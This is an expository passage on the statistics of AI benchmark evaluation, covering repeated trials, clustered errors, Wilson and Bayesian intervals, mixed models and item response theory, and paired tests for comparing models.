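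Adding more items does not reduce errors that all the items share. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined tests of AI agents. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. A model's rank often depended on the scaffold. With only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula with B and W leaves out this kind of error, so an evaluator who wants to make claims about a model that hold for any scaffold has to test several scaffolds.

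### Making do with few repeats

Repeating every item may cost too much, but repeating some can be enough to estimate W. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study a case close to benchmark accuracy, in which an evaluator wants the average over five planned runs of every task but can afford only some of the runs. They prove that one run per task cannot guarantee a narrow interval, even if the model would have produced the same result on every run, because the evaluator has no evidence that the average is right.

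Their method runs every task once and repeats a random subset. If few of the repeated tasks give conflicting results, the interval can be narrower. They tried it on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for 16 configurations of models and settings. With a limit of 1,100 answers, they ran all 880 tasks once and repeated 220. The intervals were narrower in 15 of the 16 configurations than those from 1,100 runs picked at random from the full plan, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Repeating 440 tasks, or all 880, barely changed this advantage.

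The method did much worse when a single run allowed several attempts. For agents with up to two attempts per run, it beat random selection in only 6 of 144 conditions. Its advantage is proven only for single graded answers from a fairly consistent model.

Having few trials per item is a bigger problem when the quantity of interest is not plain accuracy. A company may want to know how often a model would succeed 60 times in a row on the same task. If the model passes all five trials of an item, the direct calculation treats 60 successes in a row as certain, although a model with a 0.9 chance of success on each trial would pass all five 59% of the time and almost never manage 60. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) instead estimates the overall distribution of success chances, using a mixture of Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. With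 five trials per item, this cut the average error on two measures of success over 60 attempts from 13.7 to 1.4 points on 3,600 graduate-level questions, and from 12.9 to 4.8 points on 30 competition mathematics problems. However, standard unbiased averages were more accurate whenever there were at least as many trials as attempts being measured. Plain accuracy concerns a single attempt, so averages remain the better choice for it.

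### Items that come in groups

The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the evaluator draws the items independently, which is not the case in reading tests with several questions about each passage. In his 2024 paper, Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists already used for such data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\ne j\in c}(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})$$

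The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster c, such as two questions about the same passage. When a model with an average of 0.7 fails both questions in a pair, the product is (−0.7)(−0.7) = 0.49, which increases the variance. When it passes one and fails the other, the product is −0.21. If the questions in a cluster have nothing in common, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

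Miller's results with Anthropic's models show how large the correction can be. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school examinations, it was only 10% larger.

If all clusters have m items, a standard approximation is to multiply the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, with 0 for no similarity and 1 for identical results. If the 200 items in the example were five questions on each of 40 passages, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the single-trial interval would widen from ±6.0 to ±10.4 points. The 200 items would then give about the same precision as 67 independent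 items.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many versions of each school mathematics problem by filling in a template. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimates that going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

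Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. They use the sources in the test to estimate how much sources differ, and ten templates provide little evidence of that. Qiu tested a closely related method that resamples whole clusters, and with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one.

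Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark or a pilot covering at least 15 sources, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated sets in both benchmarks. The correction failed when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, with coverage falling as low as 76%. Models also differ in ρ, so a value from earlier models is best for planning, and the evaluator should check it against the new model's results.

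None of this matters for benchmark accuracy as long as each item goes to the model in a fresh session. The passages stay the same in every repetition, so their difficulty adds no random error. Only the answers vary randomly, and separate sessions keep one answer from affecting another.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 0% or 100%

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. With few items the approximation can be poor. It also breaks down near 0% or 100%, because the evaluator estimates the spread from the observed score. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions can't establish that the model is perfect.

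Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated benchmarks with between 3 and 100 items, where they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks. Many current benchmarks have 100 items or fewer, or consist of subtasks that do. Bowyer et al. accept that the approximation works with thousands of items, but see little reason to use it even then, since better methods are just as easy to apply.

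One of these is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The evaluator considers every possible true accuracy p and keeps those for which the observed share of right answers, p̂, is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. The important change is to calculate the standard error from p instead of p̂:

$$(\hat{p}-p)^2\le 1.96^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

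A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, which makes all accuracies equally likely, S right answers out of n lead to a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S + 1. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For a test with 20 questions, the three methods give:

| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
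|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of the last two. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage, but they consider it needlessly wide. For small benchmarks with grouped questions, they use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, which varies around the overall accuracy. It was the only method they tried that kept the right coverage at all sizes in that setting. They defend their uniform prior, which could seem arbitrary, on the grounds that it leaves the results to determine the interval. When they checked other true distributions of accuracy, coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation.

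Newer simulations support the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared methods on tests with 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples from real benchmark results, and recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores. It strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. To make a bootstrap interval, an evaluator redraws the data at random many times and records how much the average varies. These intervals were too narrow almost everywhere in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues got good coverage from a bootstrap with 99 problems and five runs each, but their version double-counts some of the noise from answering, which roughly offset the usual narrowness.

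The Wilson formula assumes one right-or-wrong result per independent item, so it does not apply directly to averages over several trials. Arawjo's software includes a version for repeated trials, but its validation is left to later work. For benchmark accuracy, an evaluator can use the pooled interval. If a model answers 200 items correctly in all five trials, Ŵ is zero and the usual interval shrinks to a single point, but the Wilson formula applied to all 1,000 answers gives 99.6% to 100%. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, pooled Wilson intervals contained the benchmark accuracy at least 99.6% of the time, so they are safe for that purpose, though wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy they would be too narrow, so a cautious choice is to apply the Wilson formula to a single trial per item, which loses the precision gained from the repeats.

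## How a generalized linear mixed model estimates accuracy

An evaluator who uses a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) writes an equation for an AI model's chance of success on each item, finds the parameter values that best fit the answers, and calculates accuracy from the fitted equation. Evaluators who work with averages instead count the right answers and measure how much the counts vary.

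### The equation

The simplest GLMM in general use for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=b_j+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,s^2)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly, $b_j$ is the model's ability, and $u_i$ is the item's easiness. The equation is the textbook form, not a quotation from Keller and colleagues.

The left side is the log-odds of success, also called the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance of success means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 25% chance has log-odds of −1.10.

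| Log-odds | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

Log-odds can take any value, so adding an ability to an easiness always gives a chance between 0% and 100%. If percentages were added instead, a model that did 20 points better than average everywhere would have a 110% chance of solving an item that the average model solves 90% of the time. The same increase in log-odds also changes the chance less when it is already close to 0% or 100%. Moving from 0 to 1.5 in log-odds adds 32 percentage points, while moving from 3 to 4.5 adds fewer than 4.

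*The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* (De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) describes a GLMM as an account of how answers arise. The terms on the right side of the equation add up to the log-odds of a right answer. The log-odds converts to a probability, and a random draw with that probability determines whether the answer is right or wrong.

Each model's ability is a fixed effect, meaning an unknown constant. The easiness values are random effects, which the GLMM treats as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The model is called "mixed" because it includes both kinds of effect. This setup suits generalized accuracy because generalizing to new items requires a distribution to draw them from, while evaluators usually want to know about particular models rather than a population of models. School testing more often treats students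 as random and questions as fixed, because examination boards reuse their questions on new students.

The same form of model has uses outside question-and-answer benchmarks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One analysis gave each reviewer a fixed effect and each paper a random effect, so that a paper with unusually many or few good criticisms would not distort the comparison.

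### Fitting it to the answers

The evaluator sees the answers but not the easiness values, and deals with this by averaging over every value they could have. Let $y_{ij}$ be the number of right answers by model $j$ in K trials at item $i$. Apart from a constant factor, the likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed answers, is

$$L(b,s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\int\Big[\prod_j p_j(u)^{y_{ij}}\,(1-p_j(u))^{K-y_{ij}}\Big]\frac{e^{-u^2/2s^2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,du,\qquad p_j(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_j+u)}}$$

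The expression in square brackets is the probability of all the models' answers to item $i$ if the item's easiness were $u$. The integral averages that probability over the normal distribution of easiness, and the outer product multiplies the averages for all the items. A computer then searches for the abilities and $s$ that maximize $L$.

The integral has no exact formula, so software approximates it. The Laplace approximation finds the value of $u$ at which the integrand peaks and replaces the integrand with a bell-shaped curve that has the same height and curvature there and a known area. The free R package lme4, which De Boeck and colleagues used, uses this method and can fit a GLMM of this kind with one line of code. The Laplace approximation can be poor when each item has few answers. Quadrature, which computes a weighted sum of the integrand's values at several chosen points, is slower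 but usually more accurate.

Bayesian sampling is the main alternative. The evaluator adds a prior distribution for the abilities and for $s$, and a program draws thousands of sets of values in proportion to their probability given the priors and the data. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty.

Every method estimates an ability for each model, a value for $s$ and an easiness for each item. An item's estimated easiness is a compromise between the answers to that item and the distribution of easiness across all items. Suppose $s$ is 1.5, every tested model has an ability of 1.5, and each tries an item once. If one model tries the item and fails, the most likely easiness is −1.26, which still gives a model of that ability a 56% chance of answering correctly. If 22 models try it and all fail, the most likely easiness is −3.95 and the chance is 8%. The item's plain average would be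 0% in both cases.

Statisticians call this pull toward the mean "shrinkage" and the sharing of information that causes it "partial pooling". The textbook *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains that partial pooling makes the fit to the observed groups slightly worse but generally makes predictions for new data better.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) presents a Bayesian method that gives each item its own prior and does not pool results across items. With a uniform prior, an item answered correctly in four out of four trials gets an estimate of 5/6, or 83%. A model that answered every item correctly in all four trials would therefore get an estimated accuracy of 83% on the whole benchmark. The adjustment is the same for every model with the same number of trials, so it does not change rankings, but it makes the estimates harder to interpret. In a GLMM, the results on the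 other items determine how much to adjust each item's estimate.

### From log-odds back to accuracy

An ability of 1.5 is not yet an accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the average chance of success over the whole distribution of items:

$$A_{\text{gen}}=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+u)}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2s^2}}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,du$$

Take a model with $b$ = 1.5 on a benchmark with $s$ = 1.5.

| Item | Easiness | Chance of success |
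|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations harder than average | −3 | 18% |
| One standard deviation harder | −1.5 | 50% |
| Average | 0 | 82% |
| One standard deviation easier | 1.5 | 95% |
| Two standard deviations easier | 3 | 99% |

The model solves an item of average difficulty about 82% of the time. Its generalized accuracy is lower because its chance of success falls 32 percentage points on an item one standard deviation harder than average, but rises only about 14 points on an equally common item one standard deviation easier.

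Three-point quadrature can be done by hand. It gives a weight of 2/3 to the average item, where the chance of a correct answer is 81.8%, and 1/6 each to items 2.6 log-odds easier and harder, where the chances are 98.4% and 25.0%. The weighted average is 2/3 × 0.818 + 1/6 × 0.984 + 1/6 × 0.250, or 75.1%. With more points, the estimate settles at 74.6%. An evaluator who converted the ability directly to a probability would get 81.8%, overstating generalized accuracy by seven points.

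The size of the correction depends on $s$. With an ability of 1.5, generalized accuracy is 82% if all items are equally hard, 75% if $s$ is 1.5, and 67% if $s$ is 3. Equal abilities on two benchmarks therefore don't imply equal accuracies.

The fitted equation also gives the between-question variance B (0.050 here) and the within-question variance W (0.140 here). To estimate benchmark accuracy, the evaluator averages the fitted chances of a correct answer over the benchmark's n questions instead of over the normal distribution.

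To get an interval for generalized accuracy, the evaluator repeats the conversion for many plausible pairs of $b$ and $s$ and takes the middle 95% of the results. Using only the most likely value of $s$ would leave out the uncertainty about $s$.

### Why the intervals can be narrower

NIST reports that, on real and simulated data, well-specified GLMMs give estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from regression-free methods, while estimating uncertainty more efficiently. The accuracy estimates are similar because this GLMM's likelihood is largest when each model's expected number of right answers on the benchmark, given all the data, equals the number it actually got. So if every model tries every item equally often, the GLMM ranks the models in the same order as their average scores.

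Part of the extra precision can come from other models' answers, which help to establish how hard each item is. If 22 models each try an item once with a 50% chance of success, the standard error of its estimated easiness is about 0.43 log-odds. With 1,000 models, it is about 0.06. Such estimates can also be stable across different groups of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used a statistical model related to this GLMM to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 items from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). Estimates from two separate groups of 500 models correlated at 0.992.

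This helps most when models have tried different items. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a new model with $b$ = 1.5 has tried a random half of them ten times each. The simple average estimates the model's generalized accuracy to within ±5.0 points. If many other models have tried all 200 items, the GLMM can correct for whether the new model's half was easier or harder than the rest. The interval could then be as narrow as ±3.8 points.

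Pooling also lets an evaluator estimate B and W from one trial per item for each model, which is impossible with only one model. If 22 models mostly fail the same items, the items must differ in difficulty, but if they fail different items, inconsistent answering explains more of the variation. This assumes that each item is equally hard for all models after accounting for their abilities.

Assuming that item difficulty follows a normal distribution adds information to the data. Once the evaluator has estimated the distribution's spread, it determines what share of the superpopulation lies at each level of difficulty. A small benchmark may by chance contain too many or too few very hard items, and the fitted distribution smooths out these imbalances.

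In the example with a complete grid, where every model tries every item, the interval for generalized accuracy would be only about 1% narrower than the one from averages, even if the evaluator knew each item's easiness exactly and could run unlimited trials. With $s$ = 3, it would be about 5% narrower. The gain is small because all the models answered the same items, so the evaluator cannot tell from their answers whether those items are, as a group, easier than the superpopulation.

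NIST's chart for GPQA-Diamond shows GLMM intervals for generalized accuracy that are narrower than those from either method based on averages. In the example, with 200 items and ten trials each, averages give ±3.5 points and a correct GLMM interval is almost the same. The two results are consistent because the gain depends on how widely difficulty varies and on which effects the GLMM contains. But a large reduction may also mean that the interval covers benchmark accuracy instead of generalized accuracy. In the example, an analyst would get that narrower interval, ±1.6 points, by treating the estimated easiness values as known constants.

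### What a wrong distribution costs

The earlier 200-item example shows why NIST's condition that the GLMM be well specified matters. The AI model in that example had a 0.95 chance of success on 120 items and a 0.45 chance on the other 80, for an accuracy of 75%. On the log-odds scale, those chances are 2.94 and −0.20. With unlimited trials, the evaluator would learn these values and fit a normal distribution with a mean of 1.69 and a standard deviation of 1.54. Averaging over that distribution gives a generalized accuracy of 76.8%, which is 1.8 percentage points too high.

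The error arises because the normal curve places most items between the two groups, where this benchmark has none. More data does not remove it. With 2,000 items in the same proportions, the GLMM's interval would be about 76.8% ± 1 point and would usually miss the true 75%, while the simple average would be centered on the right value. The problem would be easy to see in a plot of the item scores, which would form two separate clumps.

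A similar risk is harder to see when a model solves nearly every item. Its generalized accuracy depends on how common very hard items are, and the benchmark may contain only a few. The GLMM relies on the assumed curve to estimate how common they are, and it can produce a narrow interval that mostly reflects that assumption.

### The same equation in educational testing

Item response theory (IRT) has used this equation for decades. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which Truong and Koyejo write as

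$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{\theta_j-\beta_i}}{1+e^{\theta_j-\beta_i}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the ability of test-taker $j$ and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. Setting $\theta_j=b_j$ and $\beta_i=-u_i$ turns it into the GLMM above. Test specialists speak of difficulty where the GLMM has easiness, and they choose for each application whether people, items or both are random.

Treating both as fixed assumes no distribution for either, but De Boeck and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates are inconsistent, meaning that they need not approach the true values as the data grow. Each new item adds another unknown constant, and if the number of models stays at 22, the evaluator never has enough data to estimate any of these constants well.

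Truong and Koyejo also prove that, under the Rasch model, a test-taker's total score contains all the information in the answers about ability, so knowing which items the test-taker got right adds nothing. People who rank models by plain accuracy rely on this property, usually without knowing it.

The property fails if some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter version of IRT allows for this with a discrimination $a_i$ for each item:

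$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

If $a_i$ is 2, a model whose ability is one unit below an item's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has an 88% chance. If $a_i$ is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is better. The two-parameter version multiplies unknown quantities together, so it is not a GLMM, which only adds them.

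Real benchmarks seem to need a separate discrimination parameter for each item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But the estimates were unstable without priors to constrain them, and an evaluator with only 22 models has far less data for estimating the extra parameter for each item.

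The GLMM allows the chance of success to approach zero, but a model that guesses on a multiple-choice item with four options is right a quarter of the time. The three-parameter version adds a floor, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets at one divided by the number of options. In the worked example, the chance of success on an item two standard deviations harder than average was 18%. With a floor of 25%, it would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18, or 39%. A fourth parameter lowers the ceiling below 100%, for items that even the best models sometimes fail. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the four-parameter version on 11 benchmarks.

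Specialists disagree about how to handle items that don't fit the Rasch model. Truong and Koyejo describe one school that would discard them because they don't measure the same thing as the rest, and another that would keep them and add parameters to the model. The second approach is usually better for estimating generalized accuracy, because discarding poorly fitting items changes the superpopulation, and the result would describe only questions that fit the model.

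### Effects for tasks, languages and particular models

A GLMM can contain more terms than ability and easiness. A fuller version for a benchmark with several tasks or languages is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=b_j+g_t+h_{jt}+u_i+v_{ij}$$

where $t$ is the task or language to which item $i$ belongs. The term $g_t$ makes a whole task easier or harder for every model, and $h_{jt}$ allows a particular model to be unusually good or bad at it. A model trained on little Swahili text, for example, would have a low $h_{jt}$ for Swahili. Without that term, the GLMM would assume that every model loses the same amount, in log-odds, when the questions change language.

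The spread of difficulty can also differ between groups of items. De Boeck and colleagues show this with a questionnaire about verbal aggression, in which 316 people answered 24 items about what they would want to do or would actually do in frustrating situations. After accounting for the type of situation and behavior, the standard deviation of the remaining item effects was 0.21 for the "want" items and 0.46 for the "do" items. An evaluator can estimate a separate $s$ for each task in the same way. When items share a passage, a random effect for the passage accounts for the correlation between them, much as clustered standard errors do for averages.

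The last term, $v_{ij}$, measures how much easier or harder an item is for one model than the model's ability and the item's general easiness would suggest. The question may have been in the model's training data, or the model may lack a fact that other models have learned. Estimating the variance of this term requires repeated trials, because a single failure may be due to chance.

Leaving out $v_{ij}$ makes pooling look more useful than it is. Other models' answers show how easy an item is in general, but not how much easier or harder it is for one particular model. In the example where a model tried half of the items, pooling reduced the uncertainty from ±5.0 to ±3.8 points, and these model-specific differences would make that reduction smaller.

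The same kind of term can test whether graders are consistent. *Skewed Score* (2025), which presents a framework for assessing automated graders, includes effects for the grader, the model, the item and each combination of grader and item. In its demonstration with simulated scores, one item had a strong positive effect and another a negative one. The effects for combinations of grader and item were small and uncertain, so the analysis found no evidence that the graders disagreed about particular items.

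### The UK's HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a Bayesian approach, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), before NIST's report appeared. *HiBayES* uses hierarchical models, in which items belong to subdomains, subdomains belong to domains, and each level has its own distribution. Results in one domain can then inform estimates in another. The institute's HiBayES software applies these methods to logs from Inspect, its testing framework.

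HiBayES uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of Bayesian sampling in which each draw starts from the previous one. By default it runs four chains, discards the first 2,000 draws of each and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks whether the chains agree, using statistics such as R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. Passing this check means that the sampler worked, but the equation can still be wrong for the data.

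In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues describe conventional standard errors as too narrow by comparison, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. The conventional 95% interval for coding is 47% ± 2.8 points, practically the same as theirs. This version of HiBayES has no item effects and uses one answer per item, so within a domain it can improve little on the conventional interval.

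Averaging all 8,025 answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning. HiBayES instead places the overall estimate midway between the two domain scores, with a much wider interval. An evaluator could also average the two domain scores by hand, and the standard error would be small if only these two domains mattered. The wide interval is appropriate if coding and reasoning represent a larger set of domains, because two examples give little information about how much domains vary.

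With so few groups, the prior can have a large influence. In this demonstration, the prior implied that domains would typically differ by only about 0.1 log-odds, or two to three percentage points near 50%. The actual gap was 1.8 log-odds, but the thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. With 20 items per domain, the same prior would have removed nearly all of the estimated gap. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the choice of prior matters most. They respond to the objection that priors are subjective by pointing out that others can criticize an explicit prior, and they advise analysts to check what data the prior implies before fitting. Refitting with a wider prior is also worthwhile because it shows how much the result depends on the prior.

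Another demonstration used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and model. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues found that a beta-binomial version, which draws a separate success rate for each combination of model, task and reasoning setting, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial version. The separate rates capture much the same variation as $v_{ij}$, so the result suggests that agents' success depends heavily on how well a particular model suits a particular task.

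*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Stability is useful when each attempt is expensive, but it does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates less sensitive to the data. Simulations with a known true effect can test whether the stable estimates are also accurate.

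## Deciding whether one model is better than another

Whether one model is better than another can depend on which kind of accuracy is compared. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the two models were equally accurate.

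Both of NIST's findings can hold for the same pair of models because one concerns rerunning the same questions and the other concerns testing on new ones. In an example from Wang, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither model's answers vary between runs. The second model is certainly better on these questions, since every rerun would end 52 to 50. But if the two models' successes are unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference in generalized accuracy is 2 ± 14 points, and another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

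### Paired differences

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyze the n differences. If $d_i=\bar{x}_{Ai}-\bar{x}_{Bi}$ is the difference on item $i$, the standard result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar{x}_A,\bar{x}_B),\qquad SE_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

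The two variances add because luck in either score can move the difference. The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. A hard item then lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them much the same, so this shared variation has to come out of the total. It comes out twice because squaring $(a-b)$ gives $a^2+b^2-2ab$. Dividing by n and writing ρ for the correlation between the item scores gives a version that needs only the two standard errors:

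$$SE_{\text{diff}}^2=SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B$$

Suppose two models score 75% and 71% on the earlier 200-item benchmark, with ten trials per item. Both have the same standard errors as before, 1.91 points for generalized accuracy and 0.80 points for benchmark accuracy.

| Calculation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy, scores treated as independent | 1.91 × √2 = 2.70 | 4 ± 5.3 |
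| Generalized accuracy, item scores correlated at 0.7 | 1.91 × √0.6 = 1.48 | 4 ± 2.9 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.80 × √2 = 1.13 | 4 ± 2.2 |

An analyst would find a significant difference in generalized accuracy using the paired calculation, but not if they ignored the pairing. For benchmark accuracy there is no covariance to subtract, because the items are fixed and the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's. If the gap were 2.5 points instead of 4, the example would reproduce NIST's pattern. The difference would be significant for benchmark accuracy (2.5 ± 2.2) but not for generalized accuracy (2.5 ± 2.9).

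Miller recommends pairing whenever practical because it narrows the interval without requiring more data. Pairing also makes repeated trials more useful. In the example, the paired interval for generalized accuracy would be ±7.2 points with one trial per item and ±1.9 with unlimited trials. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question typically exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with accuracy of about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator uses neither pairing nor repeated trials. Using one of these methods lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

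### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a significant difference. In the example, the intervals for generalized accuracy run from 71.3% to 78.7% and from 67.3% to 74.7%. They overlap by more than three points, yet the paired difference is significant.

The overlap rule, which treats two scores as different only when their intervals don't overlap, requires too large a gap. Two 95% intervals of equal width separate only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. A proper test at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.77 standard errors for independent scores and only 1.52 for scores correlated at 0.7. Even for independent scores, the overlap rule is therefore a test at about the 0.6% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study of ecological statistics, found that 84% intervals best imitate a 5%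 test when readers judge by overlap, but that figure applies to independent samples. With a correlation of 0.7, the right level would be about 55%. The right level also varies from pair to pair because some models resemble each other more than others. Wang concludes that one error bar per model cannot, in general, work for every comparison on a leaderboard.

*TraceDance* (2026) builds tests of AI agents from records of their real use. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33.5% of its tests, with an interval of 28.7% to 38.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 29.3%, with an interval of 24.8% to 34.0%. Although these intervals overlap widely, the interval for the difference was 1.7 to 6.6 points, entirely above zero. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, still uses overlap to decide which models are indistinguishable from the leader, so it probably reports more ties than its data justify.

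If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains. This holds even when the two estimates are correlated, because the standard error of their difference never exceeds the sum of their separate standard errors. But the intervals must be for the quantity the claim is about, so non-overlapping intervals for benchmark accuracy do not establish a difference in generalized accuracy.

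### Comparing abilities in a GLMM

A GLMM with one ability per model and one easiness per item makes the comparison through a subtraction:

$$\ln\frac{p_{iA}}{1-p_{iA}}-\ln\frac{p_{iB}}{1-p_{iB}}=(b_A+u_i)-(b_B+u_i)=b_A-b_B$$

Item easiness cancels, much as shared variation does in a paired difference. In the earlier GLMM example, where easiness had a standard deviation of 1.5, accuracies of 75% and 71% correspond to abilities about 0.28 apart, so the better model's odds of success are about 1.3 times the other's on every item. With 200 items and ten trials each, the 95% interval for the difference in ability is roughly 0.28 ± 0.16, or 4 ± 2.4 points of accuracy. The evaluator has to calculate this interval for the difference, because comparing separate intervals for the two abilities would repeat the overlap mistake.

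A GLMM is most useful when models have been tested on different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated how missing results affect rankings. With complete data, averages and IRT both recovered the true ranking. When a third of the results were missing and weak systems had been tested mostly on easy items, the correlation with the true ranking fell to 0.81 for averages but stayed at 1.00 for IRT. Kang generated the data from the same equation that the IRT analysis fitted, so IRT's advantage would probably be smaller on real results.

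The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that the better model has the same log-odds advantage on every item. If some items suit one model more than another, the difference on item $i$ becomes $b_A-b_B+v_{iA}-v_{iB}$, and the last two terms don't cancel. If these model-by-item effects have a standard deviation of 1, the interval in the example grows from ±0.16 to roughly ±0.26. More trials cannot remove the extra uncertainty, and a GLMM that omits these effects will still give the narrower interval.

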